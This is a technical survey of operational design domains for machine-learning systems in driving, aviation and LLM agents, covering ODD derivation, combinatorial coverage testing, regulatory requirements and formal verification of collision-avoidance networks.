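Khastgir presents each sample ODD both as a table and as text. A table is easier to fill in, but it has no natural place for a dependency such as "no motorways in rain". The text versions also have problems. For a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the table permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", while the text permits both without mentioning depth. Another sample allows curves with a radius of less than 1/500 of a metre, or 2 millimetres, presumably meaning a radius of at least 500 metres. Generating one version from the other, as OpenODD allows, would prevent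 the first mistake. To catch the second, a reader would have to notice that the radius is impossibly small for a road.

### From the vehicle's conditions to the component's data

The shuttle's pedestrian-detection network takes pixels as input, so somebody has to translate conditions such as "minor road" into conditions on its data.

Aviation engineers already pass requirements down from the aircraft to its systems and their parts. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) extends this practice to learned components. It defines one ODD for the trained model and another for the "constituent", the model together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

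One example is a learned function for take-off. The constituent's operational design domain (ODD) runs from Mach 0 to 0.4, and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. In the example, too few recordings exist from below sea level to train on, so the model's ODD starts at zero feet. The constituent still has to work at airports below sea level, presumably with conventional software. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in service.

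Whether a data point is acceptable therefore depends on which part of the system it is being judged for. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is a legitimate extreme for the constituent but is outside the model's ODD. If a data-handling error changes 20,000 feet to 2,000 feet in a record at Mach 0.35, a flight condition from outside the take-off range looks like an ordinary one within it. Kaakai and colleagues call such a point an "inlier". A range check cannot catch it because the altered value is within the allowed range.

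Translating an operational design domain into properties of images takes more work than translating it into speeds and altitudes. *How to Design a Dataset Compliant with an ML-Based System ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this for a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing, deriving properties of the image from the aircraft's position. The following calculation shows the principle for an invented camera.

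Suppose the aircraft's ODD covers the approach from 5 kilometres to 1 kilometre before a runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, on a descent path of 3 degrees. The camera points level and has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so an object of width W at distance d appears 2,000 × W/d pixels wide. The near edge of the runway is then 18 pixels wide at 5 kilometres and 90 pixels wide at 1 kilometre. The runway's height in the image also depends on the descent angle. At 5 kilometres, the runway is 39 pixels high on a 3-degree path, 33 on a 2.5-degree path and 46 on a 3.5-degree path. The team can require images that cover these sizes and check the requirement by measuring the images.

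The dataset also needs to contain each runway size about as often as it occurs in service. At constant speed, the aircraft spends half of this stretch more than 3 kilometres away, where the runway's near edge is less than 30 pixels wide. Half of the images in service therefore come from the lowest sixth of the range of widths. A dataset with the same number of images at every width would cover the whole range but contain too few distant runways, which are probably the hardest to find.

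The team can translate weather limits into requirements on its images in a similar way. PAS 1883 suggests describing obscured air by the distance V over which it reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. The share of light left after a distance d is 0.05^(d/V). If V is 10 kilometres, 22% of the light remains after 5 kilometres and 74% after 1 kilometre. The difference in brightness between the runway and the grass beside it shrinks by about the same factor, so the team can work out how faint the runways in its dataset have to be.

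Working backwards from the image to the aircraft's position is harder. A runway that is a third longer and wider, seen from a third further away on the same path, has the same outline. An image taken from 6.7 kilometres can therefore satisfy every limit on size even though the aircraft is outside its ODD. The network cannot determine the aircraft's position from the outline, so the aircraft needs another source, such as satellite navigation.

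### Deriving an ODD from recordings

Engineers can often state the range of each parameter but not how the parameters interact, especially when weather is involved. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, therefore compute the domain's boundary from recorded operating conditions. Each record is a point with one coordinate per parameter, such as rainfall or speed.

Their program removes duplicates and treats the remaining points as "anchors". It places a kernel on every anchor, which is a smooth bump with a height of 1 at the anchor that falls towards 0 with distance. With one parameter, the kernel of anchor xᵢ is

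aᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

where σᵢ sets its width. With several parameters, each has its own width. The program then combines all the kernels into one "affinity":

A(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

If the aᵢ were the probabilities of independent events, A would be the probability that at least one of them happens. A point two widths away from a single anchor has an affinity of 0.14. With ten anchors at that distance, the affinity rises to 0.77, although none of them is close.

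This accumulation fills the spaces between anchors, but it also pushes the boundary outwards. In one test on a region up to ten units across, fixed-width kernels overshot the true boundary by 1.0 unit with few anchors and 3.4 units with many. The team then based the widths on the typical gap between neighbouring anchors, so the kernels narrow as data accumulate. With many anchors, the overshoot fell to 0.1 units.

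A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the team holds back some of the records and decides what share of them the ODD may wrongly exclude. With 999 held-back records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 100th lowest affinity. A new record from the same source then falls below the threshold with a probability of at most 10%. This guarantee does not limit how many unsuitable conditions the ODD includes. If engineers already know some forbidden conditions, the program narrows the most influential kernels until the affinity at those conditions is low enough.

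Christensen and colleagues tested the method on regions of known shape and compared it with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the anchors. The table gives the area shared by the computed and true regions divided by the area covered by at least one of them, so a perfect match scores 1.

| True region | Kernel method | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |
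| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Curved band | 0.775 | 0.338 |

The hull does well on the ring only because the hole takes up just a sixteenth of the disc. Established statistical methods ranked the test points about as well as the new method, and often slightly better. The new method's main advantage for certification is repeatability, since the same records produce the same ODD in any order. More parameters made the task harder. In a test with five parameters, 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the points outside the true region, so it depends heavily on setting the threshold from held-back records.

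The aviation test used simplified vertical and horizontal versions of a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The system's intended ranges were already known, so the team could check its results against them. The team built its vertical ODD from 622,110 anchors and its horizontal one from 385,925. In both cases, more than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. However, at a budget of 10%, the method accepted only 59% of the points inside the known vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the known horizontal one.

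### Do gaps in the data become gaps in the ODD?

An ODD computed from recordings has the same gaps as the recordings, as the aviation results show. The method was allowed to wrongly exclude 10% of valid conditions, but it excluded 41% and 54% of them. This is consistent with the 10% limit, which applies only when new conditions occur as often as they did in the recordings. Many of the test points came from parts of the known ODD that the recordings did not cover.

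Such a gap makes the ODD too small, which is usually the safer mistake. The system would treat acceptable conditions as unacceptable and use its fallback more often. Christensen and colleagues also tested whether their method would fill in a gap that should stay empty. They removed every record in which the two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull accepted 55% of test points in the gap, while the kernel method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% after the team marked the removed records as forbidden.

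A parameter that never varies causes a more dangerous gap. In every record for the vertical system, the other aircraft flies level. The kernels cannot use a parameter with only one value, so the team dropped the other aircraft's vertical speed from the calculation. As a result, an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gets the same affinity as one in level flight. An engineer would have to add the level-flight condition by hand. A parameter that nobody recorded would cause the same problem, and the team would have no column of identical values from which to notice it.

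Recordings may also include unsafe conditions, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge stay inside the ODD unless someone marks them. They did not test how well the ODD works when operation differs from the recordings or when some of the labels are wrong.

Experts leave gaps too, as the limit of Mach 0.4 shows, but they may not leave the same ones. A team can therefore produce both kinds of ODD and compare them. If the experts' list allows conditions with no recordings, the team should collect data there or narrow the list. If recordings fall outside the list, either the recordings are faulty or a requirement is missing. The comparison cannot reveal a parameter missing from both.

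### ODDs for general-purpose models

The same language model may answer medical questions, write software and draft letters, and its makers usually don't limit it to one of these uses. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that evaluating such a model's risk is "intractable" without a defined operating envelope. Her examples include GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion. She wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023 and released it again as a preprint in June 2026.

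Khlaaf bases her argument on how safety engineers assess risk. They list the hazards, then estimate how severe and how likely each one is. All three steps depend on how the system will be used. An invented drug dose, for example, is harmless in a novel but may kill someone in a hospital. Unless the use is stated, engineers can't complete the list of hazards or justify their estimates. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model, based on an ODD with five categories.

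| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application or domain | Health; law; finance |
| Users and agents | End user; person whom the data describe; human reviewer |
| Vector, meaning where a harm can arise or an attack can enter | Training data; trained model; user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Age; disability; language |
| Assets | Data; computing power; money |

Unlike PAS 1883, this taxonomy has no units or ranges. Its "Law" category, for example, covers both summarising a lease and advising a defendant. Khlaaf designed the categories to help teams think of hazards, and they can do that, but a monitor could not use them to decide whether a request lies inside the ODD. She also does not say how to estimate the likelihood of a harm, which she considers an unsolved problem for learned models.

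The argument is convincing for harms that depend on the application, but less so for harms that a user can cause through any application. Suppose a model sold for tutoring can also write working malware. Restricting it to tutoring protects people only if the restriction holds against a user who wants malware. An assessor can test both the model's ability to write malware and the restriction without first listing every possible use of the model.

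A later proposal deals with agents, meaning language models that plan and then act through software tools or robots. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, define the ODD as the set of states of the world in which an agent has certification to act. They describe these states along five dimensions:

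- the physical layout and its obstacles
- what the sensors can perceive
- context, such as the time of day and who is present
- authorisation and policy
- social norms, such as privacy

The first three resemble the conditions in a vehicle's ODD, and the other two are additions for agents that work inside institutions.

Bensalem and colleagues further limit what an agent may do inside the ODD with an "autonomy envelope", which sets its level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. In their example, a carer asks a robot to visit three rooms. The system blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in that room. A dim corridor to another room lies inside the ODD only below a certain speed, the same kind of dependency as the shuttle's rain rule. The paper is a position paper with illustrative figures, so it offers no measurements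 of how well such an ODD works. Whether the system allows a visit depends on its estimate of the state of the world, and an error in that estimate could let the robot into the wrong room.

The autonomy envelope consists mostly of controlled inputs. For example, a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds can restrict it to reading orders and issuing refunds of up to £50, and can have a person check its work after every ten actions. Ordinary software can enforce these limits whatever the model writes. Customers' messages are an uncontrolled input, and the shop has no unit, like lux for light or millimetres an hour for rain, to specify which messages the agent should handle. It can write "complaints about late parcels" in the ODD, but then a person or another model has to judge whether each message fits that description.

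## Measuring how much of the listed space has been tested

When a list of conditions has clear values and ranges, a team can measure coverage, which is the share of those conditions its tests have reached. Coverage depends heavily on what the team counts. The driver-monitoring camera's list has five light levels, four kinds of eyewear and three values for each of the other three inputs. Each test sets all five inputs, so five tests are enough to use every value at least once, but testing every combination takes 540.

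### Testing every pair of values

Combinatorial testing is a compromise between these extremes. The tester chooses a number t and covers every combination of values of any t inputs in at least one test. The camera's inputs form 128 pairs of values, such as "mirror, clear glasses", and each test contains ten of them. Covering all the pairs takes at least 20 tests, because light and eyewear form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs and each test can contain only one of those. Covering all 450 triples takes at least 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 tests.

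The plan below covers every pair in 20 tests. The letter gives the mounting position (C for steering column, D for dashboard, M for mirror), the digit gives the number of displays, and "low", "mid" and "high" are the three voltage bands.

| Light (lux) | No eyewear | Clear glasses | Sunglasses that pass infrared | Sunglasses that block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | C1 low | D3 mid | M2 high | C1 mid |
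| 1 to under 50 | D2 mid | M1 high | C3 low | D2 low |
| 50 to under 5,000 | M3 high | C2 low | D1 mid | M3 low |
| 5,000 to under 50,000 | C1 high | D3 low | M2 mid | C1 high |
| 50,000 and over | D2 low | M1 mid | C3 high | D2 high |

The same 20 tests cover 100% of the pairs, 41% of the triples and 3.7% of the full combinations, so a coverage figure means little unless the team states t. Suppose the sun reflects off clear glasses and hides the eyes, but only from a camera on the dashboard. This fault occurs only when three values combine, and the plan would miss it because it tests clear glasses in the brightest light only with the mirror camera.

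A worse flaw in the plan is that 15 of the 20 tests may reveal nothing about the camera's accuracy, because the supply voltage or infrared-blocking sunglasses mean it doesn't have to estimate gaze. Testers call this masking. The remedy is to keep a separate count of the 135 combinations in which the camera has to estimate gaze. Test 1 in the supplier's plan already runs all of them.

### Evidence from ordinary software

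Whether testing pairs or triples of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examines failure records to find that number. It gives the example of a two-condition failure in a microwave oven, which fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes.

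In a review of 342 recalls of medical devices with software faults, only 109 records gave enough detail to count the conditions that had to combine to trigger the fault. Testing all pairs of conditions would have exposed 97% of the faults in those 109, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. An analysis of 329 error reports from a NASA data system fitted the same pattern. Ariane 5's guidance failure needed only one condition, its high horizontal velocity.

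Testing only pairs has been less effective for some software. On NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, pairwise testing found over 80% of two classes of fault in the onboard planner, but only about half of the faults in the planner's engine and interfaces.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the general pattern the "interaction rule" and recommends testing all combinations of four to six values where strong assurance matters. This takes far fewer tests than testing everything. A device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10^20 full combinations, but one tool covers all pairs of input values in 180 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four values.

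### Why learned functions may behave differently

The rule that failures usually involve only a few interacting conditions comes from observing programs that people wrote. NIST's example of a two-condition fault, "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", looks like a line of code, and programmers rarely write conditions with a dozen terms. A neural network computes its output from weighted sums over all its inputs, and nothing in its training keeps the number of interacting conditions small. The failure records for browsers and medical devices are therefore weak evidence about neural networks.

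Kuhn and colleagues assume that testers can divide a continuous input into classes whose members all behave alike, so that one correct result stands for the whole class. They consider this reasonable for many programs if the classes are well chosen. The assumption is harder to defend for networks like the path planner in Hashimoto and colleagues' experiments, where a smaller camera tilt did more damage than a larger one.

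The camera's list also describes the scene rather than the pixels the network receives, so thousands of different images fit "mirror, two displays, clear glasses, 1 to under 50 lux". A network might get 98% of them right, in which case no set of listed values triggers the failure every time. Counting the conditions behind a failure then makes little sense, because they only change how often it occurs.

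Researchers have nonetheless used these counts in machine learning, mostly to compare datasets. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses "set difference" coverage, the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. If recordings from service contained 120 of the camera's 128 pairs and the training data lacked six of those, the figure would be 5%, and the team would know which six to collect. The paper cites a finding that a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) acknowledges criticism of combinatorial coverage in deep learning and proposes improving it with metric learning, which trains a model to place similar examples close together. The aim is for coverage to better predict classification errors.

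### What EASA asks for

EASA's 2024 concept paper has two objectives that bear directly on coverage. Under Objective DM-08, the evidence EASA expects includes test data that cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Under Objective LM-16, EASA expects applicants to evaluate the trained model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", and to cover the whole ODD when they check that the model's output is stable under small disturbances such as sensor noise. EASA repeats the requirement to cover all pairs for the finished component, after engineers have converted the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.

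*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains the two terms in DM-08. Data are complete if they span the combinations in the ODD, and representative if they follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes. The 20-test plan is complete for pairs but not representative, because a quarter of its tests use infrared-blocking sunglasses, which few drivers wear. Weighting conditions by how often they occur is a task for statistical testing.

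Neither objective specifies how finely to divide each parameter, and this choice can greatly change the number of tests required. For the collision-avoidance system described below, covering every pair takes at least 6,000 tests at the researchers' chosen bin sizes, while covering every combination takes more than 55 million. A 2023 joint report by EASA and Collins Aerospace proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. However, it demonstrated this on only two parameters, mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by eye.

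The rules meant to build on the concept paper are unfinished. EASA published its proposed specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, for particular fields of aviation, would follow in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency in September as still moving towards such requirements. EASA (2026) had also opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations that do not require a human to be present.

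SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, are also preparing a joint standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the responsible working group, now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The August 2025 draft was a "process standard", but the current title uses the word "considerations". Until these documents specify bin sizes, an applicant will probably have to agree them with the regulator case by case.

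### Counting the states of a collision-avoidance system

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify "the whole ODD" in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Their example is VerticalCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them how to climb or descend. Five variables describe its situation. They divided each into bins, then reduced two of the variables to a single bin each.

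| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine kinds | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

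The height bins are 30 feet deep, less than the height of an Airbus A320. The team used equal bins throughout, but its method allows finer bins for parameters that matter more to safety. Engineers can also merge related parameters, such as precipitation type and intensity, if they check that merging doesn't hide a dangerous difference.

The team then removed combinations that it considered harmless. One rule follows from how fast an aircraft can climb. The team counts a conflict when the two aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically at their closest approach. In its scenarios the other aircraft flies level, so only one's own aircraft can close the vertical gap, and it can do so at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or 53.3 feet a second. If the gap is now h feet and τ seconds remain, the gap at closest approach is at least

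|h| − 53.3τ

For a conflict to be possible, this cannot exceed 100 feet, which gives

|h| ≤ 100 + 53.3τ

With 10 seconds left, an aircraft more than 633 feet above or below cannot come into conflict, so testers can leave that case out. The limit reaches 1,500 feet, the edge of the ODD, at about 26 seconds, so with more time left, every height in the ODD stays on the list.

A second rule removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for instance when one's own aircraft is lower and descending. The two rules together left 76,416 combinations. Applying the rules to the midpoint of each bin reproduces this total. The height limit keeps 4,776 of the 6,000 combinations of height and time, and the second rule keeps 16 of the 32 vertical-speed bins, which gives 4,776 × 16 = 76,416.

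The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%, averaging roughly 300 rows each. It covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations left by the two rules, or 2.62%. Coverage fell because the rules removed about 60% of all combinations but more than two-thirds of those already tested. The earlier simulations were not designed for coverage, and the measurement is useful because it lists the 74,415 untested combinations, which the team can convert into new scenarios. Under the team's criterion, coverage is sufficient only when that list is empty.

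### Complete relative to what?

Stefani and colleagues call their reduction conservative and say it discards no safety-relevant combination. That claim largely holds for the height limit, given its assumptions, but not for the rule about aircraft moving apart. Suppose an aircraft is 15 feet below the other and descending at 100 feet a minute, with five seconds to closest approach. It will sink another 8 feet and pass 23 feet below, well inside the 100-foot threshold, but the rule removes this case because the gap is growing. If each bin is represented by its midpoint and both aircraft hold their vertical speed, 474 of the removed combinations would end in a conflict.

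The two rules also make different assumptions about one's own aircraft. The height limit allows it any vertical speed in the range, while the second rule assumes it will keep its current vertical direction, although a descending aircraft can level off and climb. The height limit alone would leave 152,832 combinations, twice as many as both rules together.

But the largest cut came before either rule was applied, when reducing two variables to one bin each removed over 55 million states, or 99.7% of the total. Using one bin for the other aircraft's vertical speed assumes that aircraft flies level, which no airline can ensure, so a certificate based on the count would have to state the restriction. If the other aircraft could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet a minute, the vertical gap could close twice as fast, and the height limit at 10 seconds would rise from 633 to 1,167 feet.

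The team dropped the previous advice because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft. Its purpose is to keep the system from switching back and forth between advice such as "climb" and "descend". A test that follows one kind of advice gives no direct evidence about what the system does after another, and restoring all nine kinds would increase the list from 76,416 entries to 687,744. The team presents the study as a proof of concept, and the simplifications are reasonable for that purpose. Still, 100% coverage of the reduced list would be complete only for intruders in level flight and only if the system's memory is ignored.

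### Other ways to divide the conditions

Micro-ODDs keep the number of tests down by starting with one narrow part of the ODD, which a team tests thoroughly before adding the next. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, did this in simulation for an automated shunting locomotive at a yard in Munich. They started with a single trip from one track to another, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They divided the trip into four sections, each more complicated than the one before, and represented every obstacle by a cube with edges of up to 3 metres.

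In 56 test runs, the locomotive's software detected cubes smaller than 2 metres, but detection became intermittent near that size and failed for larger cubes. The default settings did not group the laser points from a large object into one obstacle. A team that tested only the smallest obstacle, assuming it was the hardest to detect, would have missed this fault. The runs also showed that the locomotive stopped for objects on the neighbouring track because its map was too coarse, with 27 points for 1.5 kilometres of track. The obstacle detector was an ordinary algorithm, so the results show how the method finds faults but not how well it works on a neural network.

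Small domains are easier to test and explain, but somebody has to show that together they make up the full ODD. Four sections of one sunny trip cover only a small part of the conditions in a working yard. Using cubes avoids having to list every kind of animal and lost cargo, but it requires assuming that a system that detects a cube will also detect a person. Kaakai and colleagues instead divide an ODD according to its data, and regard the two kinds of division as independent, so a team could use both.

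Clustering groups similar scenarios so that a few can represent many. Stefani and colleagues object that one such method, developed for automated driving, does not account for complex interactions between parameters. An unusual combination could be placed in a large group of ordinary ones and never be tested separately.

Other methods measure how closely the tests surround each point in the ODD. One draws a sphere around every test and adds up the volumes, but overlapping spheres can push the "coverage" above 100%. Density estimates avoid this and reveal thinly tested regions. Similarly, Christensen and colleagues suggest choosing further tests where affinity, a measure from their method of computing an ODD, is low. These measures suit ODDs with too many parameters for a grid, since each added parameter multiplies the number of bins. However, they have no natural threshold for counting a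 region as tested, so somebody has to choose one. Statistical models of how parameters vary together can show which combinations are improbable, but if a regulator wants every combination covered, a team would need its agreement to leave those out.

Bins are the easiest of these methods to audit when a component has only a few numerical inputs, because anyone can inspect the list of empty bins. A team testing a component that interprets camera images of traffic will more likely need micro-ODDs or density estimates, and will have to defend more judgement calls.

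### One test in each bin

Stefani and colleagues count a bin as covered if it contains at least one data point, whether or not the system behaved correctly there. They acknowledge this and compare it with a known difficulty in ordinary software, where a test can run a faulty line of code without producing a wrong result.

Even a correct result is weak evidence about the rest of the bin. If the network fails in 1% of one bin, a single random test there has a 99% chance of missing the failures. If the network failed in 1% of each of the 76,416 bins, one random test per bin would produce about 764 failures. Full coverage is therefore likely to reveal a widespread weakness but can easily miss a local one.

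One response is to put more tests where failures are likely. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, start with a coverage measure that finds missing combinations of labels such as weather and lighting. Its suggestions need filtering because the combination that adds most to coverage may be an unlikely one, such as "sunny with snow and a rainbow". They then keep new test data that lower the measured performance, because a drop means the data have exposed a weakness. Performance fell on the enlarged test sets in both of their case studies, one on stop signs and the other on railway tracks. Because such a test set is deliberately difficult, its score cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in service. Sahu and Carlan also warn that untested points still have no guarantee, and recommend a run-time monitor to restrict the component's output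 there.

Mathematical proof is another option for VerticalCAS, because a proof about a small network can cover every point in a bin, but the bins still have to describe the right conditions.

### The network's own view of its inputs

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that lists of operating conditions often do not capture what is difficult for a network. People divide the world into rain, fog and types of road, but a network receives arrays of numbers, and the inputs that are difficult for it may not be the ones that people find difficult. The paper shows a painting on the side of a building that a widely used detector labelled as a bus. An ordinary list of weather and road conditions would not have led a tester to try that wall. Ryan and McDermid think that adding more conditions and edge cases would at best "plug a few more holes" and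 could give engineers false confidence.

Ryan and McDermid propose designing the network from the human list, then probing the trained network to find where it actually works. Engineers would compare the list with the results, look for ways to protect the wider system from each gap, and retrain only if a gap is dangerous and cannot be handled another way. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is, because someone would have to translate the network's internal patterns into conditions that a safety engineer can use, and each retraining might change them.

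The objection is much stronger for cameras than for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance network. VerticalCAS receives height, speed and time as numbers, so the list and the network's inputs use the same quantities. Stefani and colleagues still concede part of the objection. A network can represent two quite different situations almost identically and two similar ones very differently, so covering the inputs evenly may leave its internal patterns unevenly tested. They regard input coverage and coverage of internal patterns as complementary.

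A human list also serves purposes that a map of the network could not. Installers need to know where to mount a camera, and pilots need to know when to stop relying on a system, in terms they can observe. The list remains valid when the network is retrained, while the map might not. Somebody also has to select the inputs used to probe the network. If the supplier of the driver-monitoring camera recorded errors separately for each of the 135 combinations, the pattern of errors would give a first rough indication of where the network works. It would miss any weakness that depends on something outside the list, such as the colour of the seat behind the driver's head. Tools that record which artificial neurons respond together can help find such weaknesses by flagging combinations of internal features that the tests have never produced. An engineer would then have to look at the images that produce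 those combinations and work out what they have in common.

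## Mathematical proofs over a bounded range of inputs

A network that passes one test in a bin may still fail elsewhere in the same bin. A program called a neural-network verifier can rule this out. Engineers give it a trained network, a property that the output should have, and a "box", meaning a lowest and a highest value for each input. The verifier then proves the property for every point in the box, returns a counterexample (an input in the box whose output lacks the property), or runs out of time before doing either.

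If the box is exactly the set D of listed conditions, a proof reduces the permitted failure probability p to zero for the proved property. The distribution of inputs then does not matter, because no input in the box violates the property.

### A worked example with two neurons

Verifiers work best on networks built from simple parts, such as the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). This kind of artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Suppose a tiny invented network calculates a correction y, in degrees, for the driver-monitoring camera. Its inputs are the supply voltage v, from 9 to 16 volts, and the temperature t, on a scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (hottest):

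y = ReLU(v − 2t − 10) + ReLU(12 − v)

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 9. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the extremes of each part separately. The first bracket runs from −3 to 8, so the first neuron outputs at most 8. The second runs from −4 to 3, so the second neuron outputs at most 3. The sum is at most 11, which is too high to prove that y stays at or below 9.

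y cannot reach 11, because the first neuron outputs 8 only at 16 volts and the second outputs 3 only at 9 volts. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same voltage. Splitting the box at 12 volts solves the problem.

| Voltage | First neuron, at most | Second neuron, at most | y, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 16 V | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 9 to 12 V | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 12 to 16 V | 8 | 0 | 8 |

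The two halves together prove that y is at most 8, and therefore at most 9. The limit of 8 is exact, since y equals 8 at 16 volts and the coldest temperature. If the engineers had asked for a proof that y never exceeds 7, the verifier could have returned that point as a counterexample.

More advanced tools need fewer splits because they track the shared input. They replace each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it within the box. Here the lines are 8(v − 2t − 7)/11 and 3(16 − v)/7. Their sum has a maximum of 8, at 16 volts and the coldest temperature, so this method proves the property without a split.

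Larger networks are much harder to verify because each ReLU is either on or off, so 300 of them have 2^300 combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their tool put off splitting neurons into separate on and off cases as long as possible. After it had split about a tenth of them, the rest were often fixed as on or off.

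### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested their tool on ACAS Xu, a system that tells the remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. The developers then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault between the simulated points.

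ACAS Xu is suited to formal verification because each of its networks has only 300 neurons and five inputs, all of them physical quantities with known ranges. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each network scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

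Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these five.

| Property | Part of the box | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | At least 55,948 ft apart | Proof for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| For an aircraft approaching head-on, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 1,500 to 1,800 ft apart | Proof for all 42 networks tested |
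| For a near aircraft approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 250 to 400 ft apart | Proof for the one network tested |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Any direction, up to 60,760 ft apart | No answer |
| With large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Other aircraft behind, up to 60,760 ft apart | Counterexample |

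The counterexample was an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the team judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. When a verifier finds a violation, people still have to decide, as part of validation, whether the network or the property is wrong.

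Even a true property may contribute little to safety. In the head-on case, both aircraft fly at 960 feet a second or more, and the gap closes by at least about 1,940 feet every second. If they are at the same height and 1,800 feet apart, they will meet in less than a second. The proof shows that the network does not classify this situation as safe, but a turn at that point would come too late.

### From single answers to whole encounters

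Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks and instead prove results about whole encounters. Because parts of the real system were not public, they built two similar ones. HorizontalCAS advises turns, while VerticalCAS, whose operating conditions Stefani and colleagues later counted, advises climbs and descents. The method has four steps:

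1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells, 653,600 of them for VerticalCAS.
2. Use a verifier to find every piece of advice that the networks could give anywhere in each cell.
3. Calculate where the aircraft could be one second later if the pilot follows that advice, and mark every cell that overlaps this region.
4. Repeat from the marked cells until one of them contains a near collision, or until the set of marked cells stops changing.

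A near collision means the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. If the marked set stops changing without including a near collision, no encounter that satisfies the assumptions can end in one. The second step took 52.5 million queries and 5.5 processor-hours for VerticalCAS, and 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours for HorizontalCAS.

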